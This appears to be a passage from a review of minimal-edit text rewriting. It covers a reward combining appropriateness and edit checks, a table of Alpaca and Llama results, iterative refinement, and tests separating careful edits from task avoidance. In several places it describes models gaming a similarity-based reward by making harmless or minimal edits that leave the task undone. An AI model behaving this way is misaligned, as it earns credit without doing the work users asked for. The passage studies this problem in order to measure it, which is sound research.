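$$R = \alpha\, r_{\text{arg}}(a, E) + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{edit}}(E, a)$$

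Here $r_{\text{edit}}$ is the share of edits that pass all three checks, and $r_{\text{arg}}$ is a classifier's score for how appropriate the argument is after those edits. If no edit passes the checks, $r_{\text{arg}}$ is zero, so the model gets no credit for the quality of an argument it hasn't edited. It could still earn some reward by making harmless edits that don't address the problem.

The results show that a reward for staying close to the input can easily lead a model to avoid the task. An earlier method in the table trained a model called Alpaca to rewrite whole arguments, rewarding it for appropriateness and, in some versions, for similarity to the original.

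| Model and reward | Arguments made appropriate | Similarity to original | Human-like edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, no further training | 32.9% | 0.619 | 34.7% |
| Alpaca, appropriateness only | 72.0% | 0.191 | 11.4% |
| Alpaca, equal weights | 55.1% | 0.436 | 23.3% |
| Alpaca, similarity weighted more | 28.9% | 0.829 | 47.5% |
| Llama, no further training | 40.4% | 0.707 | 54.3% |
| Llama, appropriateness only | 89.8% | 0.326 | 31.6% |
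| Llama, full reward | 42.2% | 0.742 | 66.9% |

When similarity had more weight than appropriateness in the reward, Alpaca's edits looked more human, but it fixed fewer arguments than it had before training. Llama, trained with the full reward, avoided that decline, although the share of arguments it made appropriate rose by less than two percentage points.

Ziegenbein and colleagues then fed the model's output back to it for a total of 11 rounds. The share of arguments made appropriate rose by 24 points. Three people compared four versions of each of 100 arguments, and the version after 11 rounds came first 82% of the time, compared with 9% for the version after one round. The evaluators evidently thought the first round had changed too little. But similarity to the original fell by 0.24 over the 11 rounds, so the preferred versions may have lost some of what the writers meant.

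### Telling restraint from avoidance

The size of an edit can't show whether a model has done its task. A program repaired by changing one token is almost as close to the input as an unchanged program, but only the repaired program works. A small edit is justified if it achieves the task's purpose and a larger one would add nothing the user needs.

For code with known bugs, one can directly measure both how many of the bugs a model fixes and how many of its edits were needed. Zhu and colleagues mention PDB, another 2026 benchmark, which reports these as recall and precision. If a program has two bugs, a model that fixes one and changes nothing else has perfect precision but only 50% recall. A model that successfully rewrites the whole program has perfect recall but low precision. An unchanged copy has zero recall, however well it scores on a measure of edit size.

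A similar test would work for grammatical errors. Researchers could give a model pairs of sentences that differ only by a planted mistake in one of them. A model that copies its input would leave both sentences unchanged, one that over-edits would change both, and a careful one would change only the faulty sentence. Testing several kinds of mistake would show whether the model edits only when the correction is obvious, as the early systems did when they fixed plural endings but left wrong verbs alone.

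Simplification and changes of tone are harder to test, because people may disagree about whether a sentence needs changing. An unchanged sentence scores well on fluency and meaning, so evaluators can rate separately whether the output is simpler or has the intended tone. They can also compare the output with a second round of edits by the same model. If they prefer the second version and it keeps the writer's meaning, the first round changed too little.
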